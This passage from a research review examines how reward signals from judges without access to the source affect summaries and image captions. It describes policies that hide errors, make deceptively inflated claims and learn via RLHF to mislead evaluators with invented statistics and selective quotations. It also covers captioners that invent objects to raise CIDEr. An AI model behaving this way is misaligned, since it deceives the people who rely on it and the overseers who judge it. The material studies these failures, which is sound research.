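A belief about whole sequences of states would be impossible to write down for any realistic task, and people don't form such beliefs. In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) instead model raters as having beliefs about features. A rater reading code might consider whether it has a security vulnerability or syntax errors, how simple it is and whether it does its job. The rater's score is the sum of the features they think are present, weighted by how much they care about each. The true value is the same sum over the features that are actually present.

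In one of their examples, a rater scores four pieces of code, one of which contains a vulnerability that the rater doesn't notice. The scores therefore contain no information about how the rater feels about vulnerabilities, and a learning algorithm could infer that they are desirable. If the rater also scores a fifth piece, which looks the same to them as the flawed one except that they notice a vulnerability, the difference between those two scores is how much they dislike vulnerabilities. Training can then apply that dislike to the piece whose vulnerability they missed.

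So a judge doesn't have to catch every fault. In this theory, it is enough if the features the judge believes are present, taken across all the examples, can be added and subtracted to reconstruct the features of any real run. Lang and Forré call such a belief model *complete*. At a minimum, the judge must sometimes notice each kind of fault that matters. Developers also have to know what the judge believed in each case, including when the judge was wrong.

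Lang and Forré relax that last requirement a little. Developers can use a substitute for the true belief model if it can represent everything the true model can and is itself complete. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, on the grounds that human concepts often correspond to simple directions in them. When the judge merely lacks information and the AI wouldn't understand the available part any better than the judge does, developers can simply train the reward model on the judge's scores using only what the judge saw, then give it the full run when it scores the policy.

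In the robot-hand experiment, the reward model had the fuller input from the start. Under the proposal, it would learn from the flat picture that people like a grasped ball, and would later detect from the full scene that the hand was empty. This works only if what it learned from pictures carries over to scenes. Lang and Forré haven't tested the proposal, and they point out that one of its guarantees fails when the feedback is comparisons instead of numerical scores.

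### A judge who knows the policy

In these examples, the policy can exploit the judge's belief because that belief doesn't change with the policy's behavior. Lang and colleagues also consider a judge who knows exactly how the policy behaves and reasons perfectly. For that judge, J_obs equals J, because any errors about individual runs cancel out over all the runs the policy produces.

In the CUDA example with an even chance of success, a judge who knew that the assistant always attempts the installation and hides errors would take silence as proof of failure and value it at −5. The judge would then correctly value hiding errors at 3, below the 3.5 for showing them. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. The judge would need a new belief for every policy that training produced, and could work out the correct average without reading any logs.

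*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) studies a related situation in which an assistant and a person share the same goals and the person acts on what they see instead of rating it. It shows that if the person knows the assistant's policy, they can form beliefs that are right on average even when the assistant withholds information, though they are less certain.

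In this setting, the incentive to hide errors can reverse. Suppose logging is off and CUDA has an even chance of installing. The person must then decide whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 if CUDA installed and loses 2 if it didn't. Without a log, running it would lose 0.5 on average, so the person does nothing. With a log, they run it only when it will work and gain 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore switches logging on, because it benefits from the person's better decision and not just from their higher opinion, as it would in RLHF.

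But even an assistant with the right goals sometimes does best by withholding information. Emmons and colleagues find three reasons for this:

- The assistant may know something it has no other way to communicate. If it knows which versions of CUDA will work on a machine, it can remove the others from the list the person sees. A free and unlimited channel for messages removes this reason.
- It may want to learn what the person prefers. By making a choice between two similar machines look like a choice between two very different ones, it finds out which kind to book next time.
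- The person may make mistakes. Suppose one of two command options is better, by either 1 or 7. A short note says which is better, and a long manual also says by how much. In their model, people err more when the difference seems small. With the note, the person expects a difference of 4 and gains about 3.93 on average, against 3.86 with the manual.

The first reason applies directly to descriptions, because a caption or summary leaves out most of its source, and a reader who knows how the writer selects can learn from what is missing. If a person knows that the assistant removes only versions that won't work, they learn more from the shortened list than from the full one. Emmons and colleagues prove that, when the person takes the assistant's whole policy into account in this way, there is always a best solution in which the assistant withholds nothing useful. So an omission is not in itself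 evidence of a bad policy, but it does harm when the reader misunderstands how the writer selects.

### When the description is the observation

Lang and colleagues assume that what the judge sees depends only on the state of the world. They explicitly exclude AI systems that tell people about the results of their own actions, such as one that manages your savings and assures you that they are growing. Every policy that writes captions or summaries falls into this excluded category, because the judge observes the text the policy writes.

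The theorem still applies if we define the state to include both the photograph and whatever caption the policy has written. The judge then observes only the caption part of the state, which is the same every time that state occurs, as the theorem requires. G_obs becomes a score that depends only on the caption, which is the r(y) of the previous section.

The judge who discounted unlikely claims gave the vague caption 0.4 and "parked cars line a street" 0.82. Using the parked-cars caption instead of the vague one on an empty street is deceptive inflation, because the policy's score rises by 0.42 while its true value falls from 0.4 to 0.1, which raises the overestimation error by 0.72.

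The same judge gave the bus caption only 0.18. If a photograph does show the bus and the policy switches to the vague caption, its score rises by 0.22, its true value falls from 0.9 to 0.4, and the underestimation error falls from 0.72 to zero. By the definitions, this is overjustification, although the policy has only stopped mentioning something true that the judge wouldn't have believed. The theorem therefore covers omitting true details as well as inventing false ones, but it doesn't predict which one a given judge will lead to.

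A judge can learn less from a caption than from the terminal output. In these examples, the assistant at the terminal can suppress an error but can't produce a confirmation for a package that isn't there, so a judge who sees a confirmation can rule out every run in which the installation failed. A caption doesn't let the judge rule anything out, because the writer can produce any caption whatever the photograph shows. The judge's belief depends entirely on what they expect photographs to show and how far they trust the writer.

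## What has feedback on summaries and long documents shown?

Unlike a blind user judging a description of a photograph, someone judging a summary can usually check the source, if they have it and have time to read it. Researchers can therefore collect ratings of the same summaries from people with and without the article, and measure how much the ratings differ.

### Ratings with and without the article

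In *Revisiting the Gold Standard*, Liu, Fabbri and colleagues (2022) compared how crowd workers scored summaries with and without the source article. The comparison was part of RoSE, a large collection of human judgements of summaries. Twelve systems summarised 100 news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and three workers scored each summary from 1 to 5. In one version of the task, the workers saw only the summaries and scored them by preference. In another, they also saw the article and scored how well each summary covered its important information. The same pool of workers did both.

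When Liu and colleagues averaged each system's scores, the averages with and without the article had a correlation of 0.926, where 1 would mean that they rose and fell exactly together. Systems that wrote longer summaries tended to score higher, with a correlation between length and score of 0.833 without the article and 0.875 with it. Twelve systems are too few for a precise estimate, but the low end of the 95% confidence interval for the 0.926 correlation is still about 0.75.

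The researchers also looked at four workers who had each rated about 20 examples. On average, a worker's scores with the article had a correlation of 0.404 with the same worker's scores without it, but only 0.188 with the average score that other workers gave with the article. So how much a worker liked a summary without the article predicted their rating with it better than the ratings of other workers who had the article. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the full set of ratings, where agreement between workers was 0.35 without the article and 0.22 with it, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

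A second comparison included GPT-3, a general-purpose language model, and the reference summaries that came with the articles. Liu and colleagues had split each reference into single facts, and workers counted how many of those facts each system's summary contained.

| Writer | Score without the article | Score with the article | Share of the reference's facts | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
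| GPT-3 | 3.72 | 3.76 | 27% | 69.5 |
| BART | 3.58 | 3.52 | 37% | 69.5 |
| BRIO | 3.51 | 3.49 | 43% | 66.4 |
| T0 | 3.33 | 3.24 | 30% | 61.6 |
| Human reference | 2.85 | 2.94 | – | 54.9 |

Seeing the article barely changed any of the scores. GPT-3 came first in both versions, although its summaries contained the fewest facts from the reference. The workers may not have been mistaken, because whoever wrote the reference may have chosen different facts from the ones a reader would want. Longer summaries can also cover more facts, so some link between length and coverage is reasonable.

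None of this measures faithfulness directly. Liu and colleagues asked about coverage when workers had the article, so a worker who noticed an invented detail had no separate score for it. We therefore can't tell from the study whether people with an article catch fabrications. It does show that judges who have the source may still give scores that don't depend on it.

### Labellers who had the text

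In OpenAI's early experiments with RLHF on summaries, the judges could see the source text. For *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues trained a version of GPT-2 to summarise news articles and Reddit posts. The judges read a text of at most 500 tokens (word pieces) and picked the best of four summaries. Their instructions were to mark down inaccuracy and repetition, but didn't mention copying.

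The policy trained with 60,000 labels learned to copy whole sentences from the source, doing so 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. The researchers then checked 30 summaries of each kind themselves, counting a summary as accurate only if the source supported every statement in it.

| Training | Accurate summaries of Reddit posts | Accurate summaries of news |
|---|---|---|
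| None for this task | 6 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Human feedback | 26 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Imitating reference summaries | 8 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Imitating reference summaries, then human feedback | 11 of 30 | 20 of 30 |

Human feedback made the first model far more accurate, but mainly by getting it to stop paraphrasing. The model in the last row copied much less, and human feedback made little difference to its accuracy. It still made false statements by swapping names and joining sentences.

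Ziegler and colleagues suggest that copying may be the easiest way for a model to be accurate. They also suggest that it may reflect how the labellers worked, because looking for copied sentences is much faster than checking a paraphrase. The labellers preferred the copying model's summaries to the human-written references on 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles, which the researchers took as a sign that labellers weren't judging quality as intended. The labellers preferred the first three sentences of the text to both the model's summaries and the references.

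These labellers seem to have rewarded the kind of accuracy that was easiest to verify. As with the exact quotations discussed earlier, this protected them against invented content but not against selective copying.

The timing of the feedback also mattered. In their main experiments, Ziegler and colleagues kept collecting labels on the policy's latest summaries during training. When they instead collected all the labels before training began, the model often summarised Reddit posts inaccurately. Labellers reading the posts could have caught those errors, but by then the reward model was fixed.

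### Reading the summary before the post

In the follow-up, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues put more effort into training and managing the labellers. They paid them by the hour, trained them on shared examples, answered their questions in a chat room and dismissed the weakest. Labellers agreed with the researchers on 77% of the comparisons in a test set, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other.

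Labellers first read the summaries without the Reddit post and wrote down what they took them to mean, which Stiennon and colleagues call "naive interpretations". They then read the post and said which summary was better, on a nine-point scale of confidence. The researchers found that this order exposed ambiguities that a labeller might miss after reading the post, because someone who already knows the story fills in the gaps.

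The same person therefore judged the summaries before and after seeing the post. Someone who hasn't seen the post is the right person to judge whether a summary is clear, but checking whether it is true requires the post. The reward model also received the post with each summary.

The labellers later rated summaries separately for coverage, coherence, accuracy and overall quality. Accuracy meant how far the summary's statements could be found in the post. The policies trained on feedback scored higher on all four measures than those trained to imitate human-written summaries, with the biggest gain in coverage. The accuracy scores came from the same kind of labeller who had supplied the training data, so they aren't fully independent. But the posts had at most 512 tokens, which is short enough for labellers to check a summary against the post properly.

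Stiennon and colleagues also tested whether the reward model could detect errors. They swapped the roles of people in reference summaries so that, for example, the person who apologised became the one who received the apology. Their larger reward model scored the original higher 97.2% of the time. This is encouraging, although some swapped summaries would probably look odd even to a judge who hadn't read the post.

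The same reward model was biased towards longer summaries. When people had improved a summary by making it shorter, the model scored the improved version higher only 62.6% of the time, whereas human evaluators preferred it 76.4% of the time. When the researchers optimized a policy very heavily for the scores of an earlier reward model, the scores eventually rose while people liked the summaries less.

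### Summaries of summaries

Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, estimated that having people read a whole novel for every comparison would cost more than 50 times as much per data point as their own method. They cut each book into passages and had a version of GPT-3 summarise each one. They then joined the summaries of neighbouring passages, typically 10 to 13 of them, and had the model summarise the result. They repeated this until they had one summary of the whole book.

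Labellers compared pairs of summaries at each level. At the lowest level, they judged summaries of a passage from the book. At higher levels, they had not read the book and judged summaries of text the model had written.

In each comparison, the labeller could see the material that the policy was summarising. The missing original text becomes a problem only when the steps are combined. If a passage summary wrongly reports that a character has died, the labeller at the next level has that summary as their source, and a careful labeller will prefer the version that repeats the error. Wu and colleagues also scored each step separately, so a false statement in the final summary did not lower the reward for the passage summary that introduced it.

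Small error rates can add up over several rounds of summarising. A book that needs three levels of joining goes through four rounds. If each round distorted one claim in 20, about 81% of the claims that reached the final summary would still be accurate.

Omissions are harder to catch than errors. The model and the labeller saw summaries of earlier passages, but not of later ones. If a passage mentions a key that turns out to matter 200 pages later, leaving it out looks like good editing. This may partly explain why the finished summaries, as Wu and colleagues report, often left out important details or missed the broader context. They judged that the summaries matched human quality for about 5% of books.

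The method does let readers trace a claim in the final summary back to the original text. One of the model's summaries of Barack Obama's memoir *A Promised Land* mentions a woman called Laura who has breast cancer, without explaining who she is. Readers can't tell from the final summary alone whether she belongs there, but they can use the intermediate summaries to trace the mention to a single passage and read it, which is much quicker than searching the book. This makes it practical to check a few suspicious claims even when nobody can check them all.

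### Three minutes with a long story

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) directly tested whether RLHF makes a model's false claims about a text harder for people to catch. The study used QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. For each question, the model chose between the right answer and a tempting wrong one, and wrote an argument for its choice. People without a time limit had already established the right answers.

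The researchers trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, with two reward models. The task-specific one was trained on people's evaluations of arguments about QuALITY questions, and the general one on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users enter their own prompts and compare answers from two models.

To measure the effect on people, Wen and colleagues hired 35 evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, and paid them twice as much for a correct verdict as for an incorrect one. The evaluators saw the passage, the question, both possible answers and the policy's argument, and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. Reading the passage alone would take about 15 minutes at an ordinary speed.

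| Reward model | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted | All verdicts that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Task-specific | 41.0% before training, 65.1% after | 42.9% before, 58.5% after |
| General | 46.7% before training, 70.2% after | 40.8% before, 48.2% after |

The first column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so differences in question difficulty can't explain the rise. Training hardly changed how often the policy was right. After training with the task-specific reward model, the evaluators did worse than chance. They used the full three minutes in both conditions, and more than 70% of them made more errors with the trained policies.

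Evaluators' comments help explain why. Both the starting policy and the trained ones invented evidence, but the trained ones' inventions were more convincing. On a question about the effect of redirecting money to open-access journals, a trained policy chose the wrong answer and backed it with made-up statistics on the economic benefits of open access. An evaluator gave those statistics as a reason for agreeing. Trained policies also argued more consistently for a single answer, whereas the starting policy sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other.

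In other cases, the policy quoted real fragments of the passage that seemed to support a false answer. In one story, beings called Belphins are robots, but a trained policy used quotations to argue that they were an alien race. Checking whether the quotations were genuine would not have exposed this, because the evaluator needed the parts of the story that the policy had left out.

Wen and colleagues also ran a programming experiment, in which the share of incorrect programs that evaluators accepted rose from 29.6% to 47.9%. The evaluators could see and run all the code, and the model was rewarded during training for passing the two easiest tests. The experiment is therefore mainly about judges who can see the material but can't assess it in the time they have.

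### Who had seen the story during training

The evaluators in the final test had the passage but not enough time, whereas the reward models did not receive the passage. In an appendix, Wen and colleagues list the inputs to the task-specific reward model as the question, the options, the chosen answer and the argument. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the code and found that neither reward model received the passage when it scored the policy.

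The people whose judgments trained the reward models had different access to the source material. The task-specific reward model learned from judges in an earlier debate experiment, who didn't have the whole story either but had help, such as a tool that marked which quotations were genuine. The general reward model learned what people like in an answer from Chatbot Arena voters, who judged answers to their own prompts and so had whatever material they had supplied. It then had to apply this to stories it couldn't see.

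Both question-answering experiments clearly trained the policy with a judge that lacked the source. What the policy learned from this judge also worked on people who had the source but were short of time.

The difficulty is in the policy's input. Chandna and colleagues found that the code cut each story to a few hundred tokens before passing it to the policy. They gave GPT-4o the full and shortened versions, and in about 86–88% of cases it judged that the shortened one did not contain enough to settle the question. The policy had to name an answer anyway. When they repeated the training, the policy settled on one letter, A or B, and gave it about 98% of the time.

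In the other examples so far, the policy sees something that the judge doesn't. Here, in most cases, neither had seen the relevant part of the story. A policy that hasn't seen that part can't learn to report it accurately, whatever the judge rewards, so it can only guess and make the guess sound good.

According to Chandna and colleagues, the original team said it limited the information deliberately to imitate real evaluation, in which people don't have time to check long documents. This reasonably justifies a reward model without the story, since real judges often lack it. It is less convincing for the policy, because a model that summarises or answers questions about a document normally has the document. The paper also didn't mention the shortened stories.

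### Running the experiment again

Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model and changed three things. They gave the full story to both the policy and the reward model, replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, and rewrote the prompts. The new prompts included instructions to reason before answering and described a system for marking quotations that matched the story. In a further run, they kept the new model and prompts but removed the full story.

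| Model and prompts | Policy's view of the story | Reward model's view of the story | Accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Shortened | None | About 50% |
| New | Shortened | None | Little better than chance |
| New | Full | Full | 72% |
| New | Full | None | Not tested |

Guessing between two options would give the right answer 50% of the time. The policy in the third row started at 49%, so training taught a good deal about the right answers with access to the story and almost nothing without it. But the policy and the reward model gained access together, so the result doesn't show how much each one's access contributed.

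The last row would be the most informative, because the policy would have read the story and the judge wouldn't have, as when someone reads a summary because they have no time for the original. If true answers are easier to argue for convincingly, accuracy might rise even though the judge hasn't read the story. If good arguments for wrong answers score just as well, training would do little to make the policy use what it had read. Each run needed eight powerful processors for about three days, which partly explains why Chandna and colleagues ran so few.

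Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation, so they haven't shown that the original false-positive rates were wrong. The trained policies' arguments did mislead Wen and colleagues' evaluators more often. Chandna and colleagues dispute whether ordinary training would produce such a policy. They accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, but argue that Wen and colleagues' setup made the effect much larger.

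Wen and colleagues had run their own control, which rewarded the policy if and only if its answer was correct. Evaluators judged a subset of 160 questions. The policy's accuracy went up, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers rose much less than with the flawed reward models. If the policy in this control was given the same shortened stories, it must have found some basis for choosing, perhaps in the few questions that were still answerable or in the wording of the options.

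In the control, the reward ignored the argument, so the judge's knowledge was not the only difference from the main experiment. The control's arguments were generally unconvincing and left evaluators unsure. Its policy misled people less, but we can't tell how much of that was because the reward was accurate and how much was because nothing rewarded the policy for sounding persuasive. A closer comparison would use a judge who knows the story and also scores the argument.

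The experiment is good evidence that feedback from a judge who can't see the source can make a policy more convincing when it is wrong, if the policy mostly doesn't know the answer. It is much weaker evidence that such feedback will teach a policy to misreport a document it has read.

### Checking against the source or against the world

The limit on text length that contributed to the shortened stories has largely disappeared. Llama 2 could take in 4,096 tokens, and Llama 3.1 can take in 128,000, so developers can now give a reward model most documents in full. Evaluators still have to decide what to ask about a summary and what to check it against.

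*Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, by Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind RoSE, compared human reference summaries with those of five leading models from early 2026, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Crowd workers rated the summaries on separate scales for faithfulness, informativeness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked them overall. The sources came from five collections and included very long documents and sets of several documents.

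The workers ranked the human summary above any given model's 66–90% of the time. Human summaries scored higher on informativeness and faithfulness, by 0.17 to 0.51 points out of 5, but were less coherent than those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The five models also judged the summaries, excluding their own, and preferred the human ones on informativeness and faithfulness. A single overall preference can hide this trade-off between accuracy and coherence. Separate scales make the rater consider accuracy, but checking a summary of a very long document still takes hours.

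Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues also used four automatic methods that split a summary into single claims and check each one against outside sources of knowledge. They did this because a check against the source alone treats every addition as an error. For example, if a public summary of an astronomy paper correctly explains what a neutron star is, but the paper doesn't, a source-only check counts the explanation as an error. In a collection of science news where the instructions invited such explanations, human summaries scored below the models' average when the researchers checked claims only against the source. Their scores recovered when outside knowledge counted as support.

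Checking claims against outside knowledge can show that they are true, but not that the document makes them. A model that ignored a medical paper and recited well-known facts about the disease could do well on this check while telling the reader nothing about the paper. For a private contract or a patient's notes, there may be no outside source to consult.

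## What happened when image captions were rewarded without the image?

From about 2017, researchers routinely trained captioning models to maximize CIDEr, a score that compares a model's caption with captions from people who saw the same photograph. CIDEr doesn't use the photograph itself, so its only information about the photograph is what those people wrote down.

CIDEr breaks each caption into single words and phrases of up to four words. It gives more weight to those that are rare across the whole collection, so "surfboard" counts for more than "a man". It then measures how similar the weights in the model's caption are to those in each reference caption, and averages the results. MSCOCO, the standard collection of photographs, has five reference captions per image.

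The usual way to train on CIDEr was self-critical training, which Rennie and colleagues introduced in 2017. The model first learns to imitate human captions. Then, for each photograph, it writes one caption by sampling words according to their probabilities and another by always taking the most probable word. The reward for the sampled caption is its CIDEr score minus the other caption's. Training makes the sampled caption more likely if the reward is positive and less likely if it is negative.

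### Counting objects that aren't there

Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, examined what this did to accuracy. Their measure, CHAIR, covers 80 kinds of object and has two versions:

CHAIR_i = invented objects / all objects mentioned

CHAIR_s = captions with an invented object / all captions

An object counts as invented if it appears in neither the annotators' labels for the image nor any reference caption. The researchers needed both because people often leave objects out of captions.

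In one example, a photograph shows a woman on a phone. One model wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but there is no bench. One of the three objects mentioned is therefore not in the photograph, so the caption's CHAIR_i is 1/3. Another model wrote only that a woman was talking on a cell phone. The caption with the bench scored 0.87 on CIDEr, while the accurate one scored 0.54.

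Rohrbach and colleagues compared five models trained only by imitation with versions that also had self-critical training. CIDEr scores here are multiplied by 100, as is usual.

| Model | CIDEr | Captions with an invented object | Mentioned objects that were invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRCN | 90.8 → 93.0 | 17.7% → 17.7% | 12.6% → 12.9% |
| FC | 95.8 → 103.9 | 15.4% → 14.4% | 11.0% → 10.1% |
| Att2In | 102.0 → 106.7 | 10.8% → 12.2% | 7.9% → 8.4% |
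| TopDown | 107.6 → 117.2 | 8.4% → 13.6% | 6.1% → 8.8% |
| TopDown-BB | 113.7 → 120.6 | 8.3% → 10.4% | 5.9% → 6.9% |

CIDEr scores rose for all five models. The share of captions with an invented object rose for the three models that could focus on different parts of the image, stayed the same for LRCN and fell for FC.

Some of the rise depends on how the models generate captions. These figures come from beam search, which keeps the five most promising partial captions at each step instead of one. Without beam search, the self-critical version of Att2In invented objects in 10.8% of captions, compared with 12.2% with it. The imitation-trained models invented objects more often without beam search, so Att2In no longer shows an increase.

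Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (2021), in *Let there be a clock on the beach*, didn't use beam search and still found an increase. Self-critical training raised the CIDEr score of their version of TopDown from 108.4 to 121.5, and the share of captions with an invented object from 10.1% to 11.9%. For a newer model, AoA, CIDEr rose from 111.0 to 127.2 and the share of captions with an invented object from 9.1% to 9.6%, although the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell slightly. The figures for the other models in the paper's table come from Rohrbach and colleagues, so only these two add independent evidence.

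Biten and colleagues also gave each model a list of the objects that a separate program had detected in the image. With the list, TopDown invented objects in 6.4% of captions before self-critical training and 5.9% after it. AoA's rate still rose, from 7.1% to 7.8%. So the effect of the same reward can depend on how much information about the image the policy receives.

These results come from older, small models that learned captioning from about 113,000 photographs. Current captioners start from large multimodal models, so the percentages don't show how often a current model invents objects.

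### Why a few captions can't replace a photograph

A simplified version of CIDEr shows why the metric can't distinguish a true detail from a false one when the reference caption mentions neither. Suppose the simplified version counts only single words, all with equal weight. The score is the number of shared words divided by the square root of the product of the two captions' lengths. If the reference is "woman, phone, street", the caption "woman, phone" scores 2/√(2 × 3), or 0.82. Adding "handbag" lowers the score to 2/√(3 × 3), or 0.67, even if the woman is carrying one. Adding "bench" when there is no bench also lowers it to 0.67.

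The reward can also encourage the policy to guess, even when the reference probably doesn't mention the guessed object. Suppose the policy can't identify what the woman is sitting on, and the reference's third word may be "bench" or something else. Adding "bench" scores 1 if the reference has it and 0.67 if not, compared with 0.82 for leaving it out. Guessing raises the average score if the chance that the reference mentions a bench is above about 45%, or about 37% if the uncertain word counts double, as a rarer word might.

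This problem is milder than the one in the bus example, where the judge had no information about the particular photograph. When the image clearly shows no bench, the policy gains little by mentioning one, because the reference captions probably don't either. When the image is unclear, the reward encourages the policy to guess what a person would have written.

The errors that Rohrbach and colleagues found are consistent with this account. Most invented objects suited the scene, such as a surfboard on a beach. The most common was a dining table, which often appeared in captions after the words "sitting" or "on top". Models that invented more objects also tended to make the same mistakes as a text-only language model.

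CIDEr did little to discourage such errors. When the researchers stopped TopDown from naming absent objects, one caption changed from an invented cat on a bed to a bed with a blanket and pillow, but its CIDEr score fell from 69.7 to 52.5. Across individual captions, the correlation between CIDEr and having no invented objects was only 0.19 to 0.26, and lowest for TopDown, the best of the three models tested.

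An earlier team had instead rewarded a captioning model for writing captions that another network couldn't tell from human ones, and this moved both measures the other way. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 10.7% to 8.2%, and CIDEr fell from 100.4 to 79.3. Human evaluators had found the quality of the two models' captions comparable, so choosing by CIDEr would have meant rejecting the model that invented objects less often.

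### A reward model that saw the image and missed the errors

Sun, Shen and colleagues trained LLaVA, an open multimodal model, on feedback from people who could see the images (*Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, 2023). The workers compared pairs of answers in 10,000 conversations. They chose the answer with fewer hallucinations and considered helpfulness only if the two were tied. The reward model also received the images.

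Even with access to the source, the reward model sometimes failed to detect hallucinations. Sun and colleagues had built it from the same kind of fine-tuned model as the policy, and it had similar trouble connecting words to images.

To fix this, they added the five human captions to the reward model's input for general questions about MSCOCO images, both when they trained it and when it scored the policy. They also penalised long answers, and wrong answers to questions with a known answer.

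| Training of the smaller policy | General quality (LLaVA-Bench) | Avoiding hallucination (MMHal-Bench, out of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 86.3 | 1.8 |
| Ordinary RLHF | 93.4 | 1.8 |
| RLHF with added facts and penalties | 94.1 | 2.1 |

Ordinary RLHF made the answers score much better in general but no better on hallucination. Sun and colleagues attribute this to the policy writing longer answers instead of more accurate ones. Adding the captions and penalties then brought a modest improvement, but the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

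The hallucination test itself used a judge without the image. The version of GPT-4 available to the researchers accepted only text, so they gave it the names of the objects in the image and a human-written answer to each of the 96 questions. In a check on two models' answers, its verdicts agreed with people's 94% of the time. Text can work well in place of an image if someone writes it for the exact question being judged, but a general caption may leave out the relevant detail.

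Many errors remained. A score of 2.1 out of 6 is low, and Sun and colleagues warn that short or evasive answers can do well on the test. One of their examples asks about the gender of a person riding a motorcycle, but nobody is riding it. The trained model says that it can't determine "the rider's gender", which is more cautious than guessing but still implies that there is a rider.

### Checking one claim at a time

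By 2026, multimodal models were good enough at reading images to check individual claims. In *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), Google's Gemini 3 Pro receives the image, the policy's caption and a reference caption that Gemini wrote earlier. It lists the differences between the captions and checks each one against the image. The policy is not penalized for mentioning true details that the reference lacks.

The judge also rates how serious each error is, usually rating false claims worst and omissions next. Suppose it finds four differences, and the policy's caption has one false claim with a weight of 1.6 and one omission with a weight of 1.25. The weights of these errors total 2.85 out of a possible 6.4, so the reward is 1 − 2.85/6.4, or about 0.55. Another version of the reward also counts the reference's errors, so the policy scores above 0.5 only if it does better than the reference.

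For comparison, the researchers had the same judge look at the image and give a single score from 0 to 10. This quickly reduced false claims, but the captions became much shorter and left out more. The judge was told to penalise hallucination more than omission, so captions could score well by saying less. On a benchmark that combines correctness and coverage, the average score fell from 69.5 before this training to 67.9 when the judge also had a reference caption, and to 65.8 when it had only the image. The claim-by-claim reward that compared the policy with the reference raised the average to 71.5.

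Scoring claims separately let the researchers adjust the trade-off but not remove it. They tried different weights for minor, medium and serious errors, and counted the remaining errors on 160 images with human-written captions.

| Weights for minor, medium and serious errors | False claims per image | Missing facts per image |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.18 | 0.49 |
| 1, 1.25, 1.6 | 1.60 | 0.76 |
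| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1.32 | 0.92 |

Going from the top row to the bottom removes 39% of the false claims and nearly doubles the omissions.

The policy could also avoid errors by hedging, for example by calling an object "red or orange". The judge treats this as an error when the image is clear. A separate program counts hedging phrases, allows about one for every 90 words, and cuts the reward by nearly 10% for each extra one. This program doesn't use the image, so it penalises honest doubt about a blurred photograph as much as evasion.

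Gemini wrote the references, judged the captions during training and counted the errors afterwards, so anything it tends to miss could affect all three steps. Three human experts checked about 300 of its error labels and found 87% correct. When GPT-5.2 repeated the counts, its results correlated with Gemini's at 0.54 for false claims but only 0.33 for missing facts.

### When accuracy and coverage both improved

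*VCap* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar combination of image and reference caption but scores correctness and completeness separately. After two rounds of training, the policy's factuality score on the image benchmark CapMAS rose from 76.3 to 86.4, and its coverage rose from 71.3 to 74.2. On the video benchmark VCapsBench, coverage rose from 71.7% to 83.6%, but the rate of claims inconsistent with the video also rose, from 11.8% to 13.7%.

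Human annotators then checked errors that an AI model had proposed for captions of 500 images. They confirmed 494 false claims and 4,137 omissions in VCap's captions, compared with 996 and 7,997 in GPT-5.4's. Seed 2.0 Pro's captions had slightly fewer false claims than VCap's (442) and slightly more omissions (4,289). VCap's captions averaged 1,511 words, while those of the other four models averaged between 351 and 497. VCap therefore made far fewer confirmed errors per word, but a blind person who wants to know what is on the counter may prefer a shorter caption.

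The count may also make long captions look more accurate than they are. The AI model found possible errors by comparing each caption with the other models' captions, so if VCap invented a detail in a part of the picture that no other caption described, nothing would have prompted a check.

The training reward has the same gap, as the paper's own mathematical model makes clear. Suppose an image contains N facts, the reference covers m of them at random, and the policy makes k errors, each about a different fact. The reward catches an error only if the reference covers that fact. The probability that it catches none is

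(N − m)/N × (N − m − 1)/(N − 1) × …, with k factors.

If a reference covers 20 of 100 facts at random and a caption gets three of the 100 wrong, the chance that all three errors go undetected is about 51%. Each further error makes detection more likely, so the best policy in this model makes none. But real references usually describe the main subject, so errors about the background are more likely to go undetected. The policy also gains by covering whatever the reference might mention, which may help explain why its captions are long.

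### How much does the judge need the image itself?

Lu and colleagues repeated the first round of training with either the image or the reference caption removed from the judge's input.

| What the judge had besides the policy's caption | Factuality | Coverage | Recall on a second benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reward training | 76.3 | 71.3 | 55.6 |
| Image and reference | 81.5 | 74.0 | 58.8 |
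| Reference only | 81.4 | 73.8 | 56.5 |
| Image only | 76.3 | 70.2 | 53.2 |

The judge without the image produced almost the whole gain in factuality, while the judge with only the image produced none. This is compatible with the experience with CIDEr because the two rewards treat extra detail differently. CIDEr lowers the score for any word the references lack. VCap's judge compares meanings and looks for contradictions and omissions, so a true detail outside the reference doesn't lower the score. The image still helped, since removing it reduced recall on the second benchmark.

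A reference helps even a judge that can see the image, because it suggests what to check. *ClaimDiff-RL* reports that Gemini found 1.52 false claims and 0.80 missing facts per image when it had a human-written reference, but only 0.97 and 0.44 when it assessed the same captions without one.

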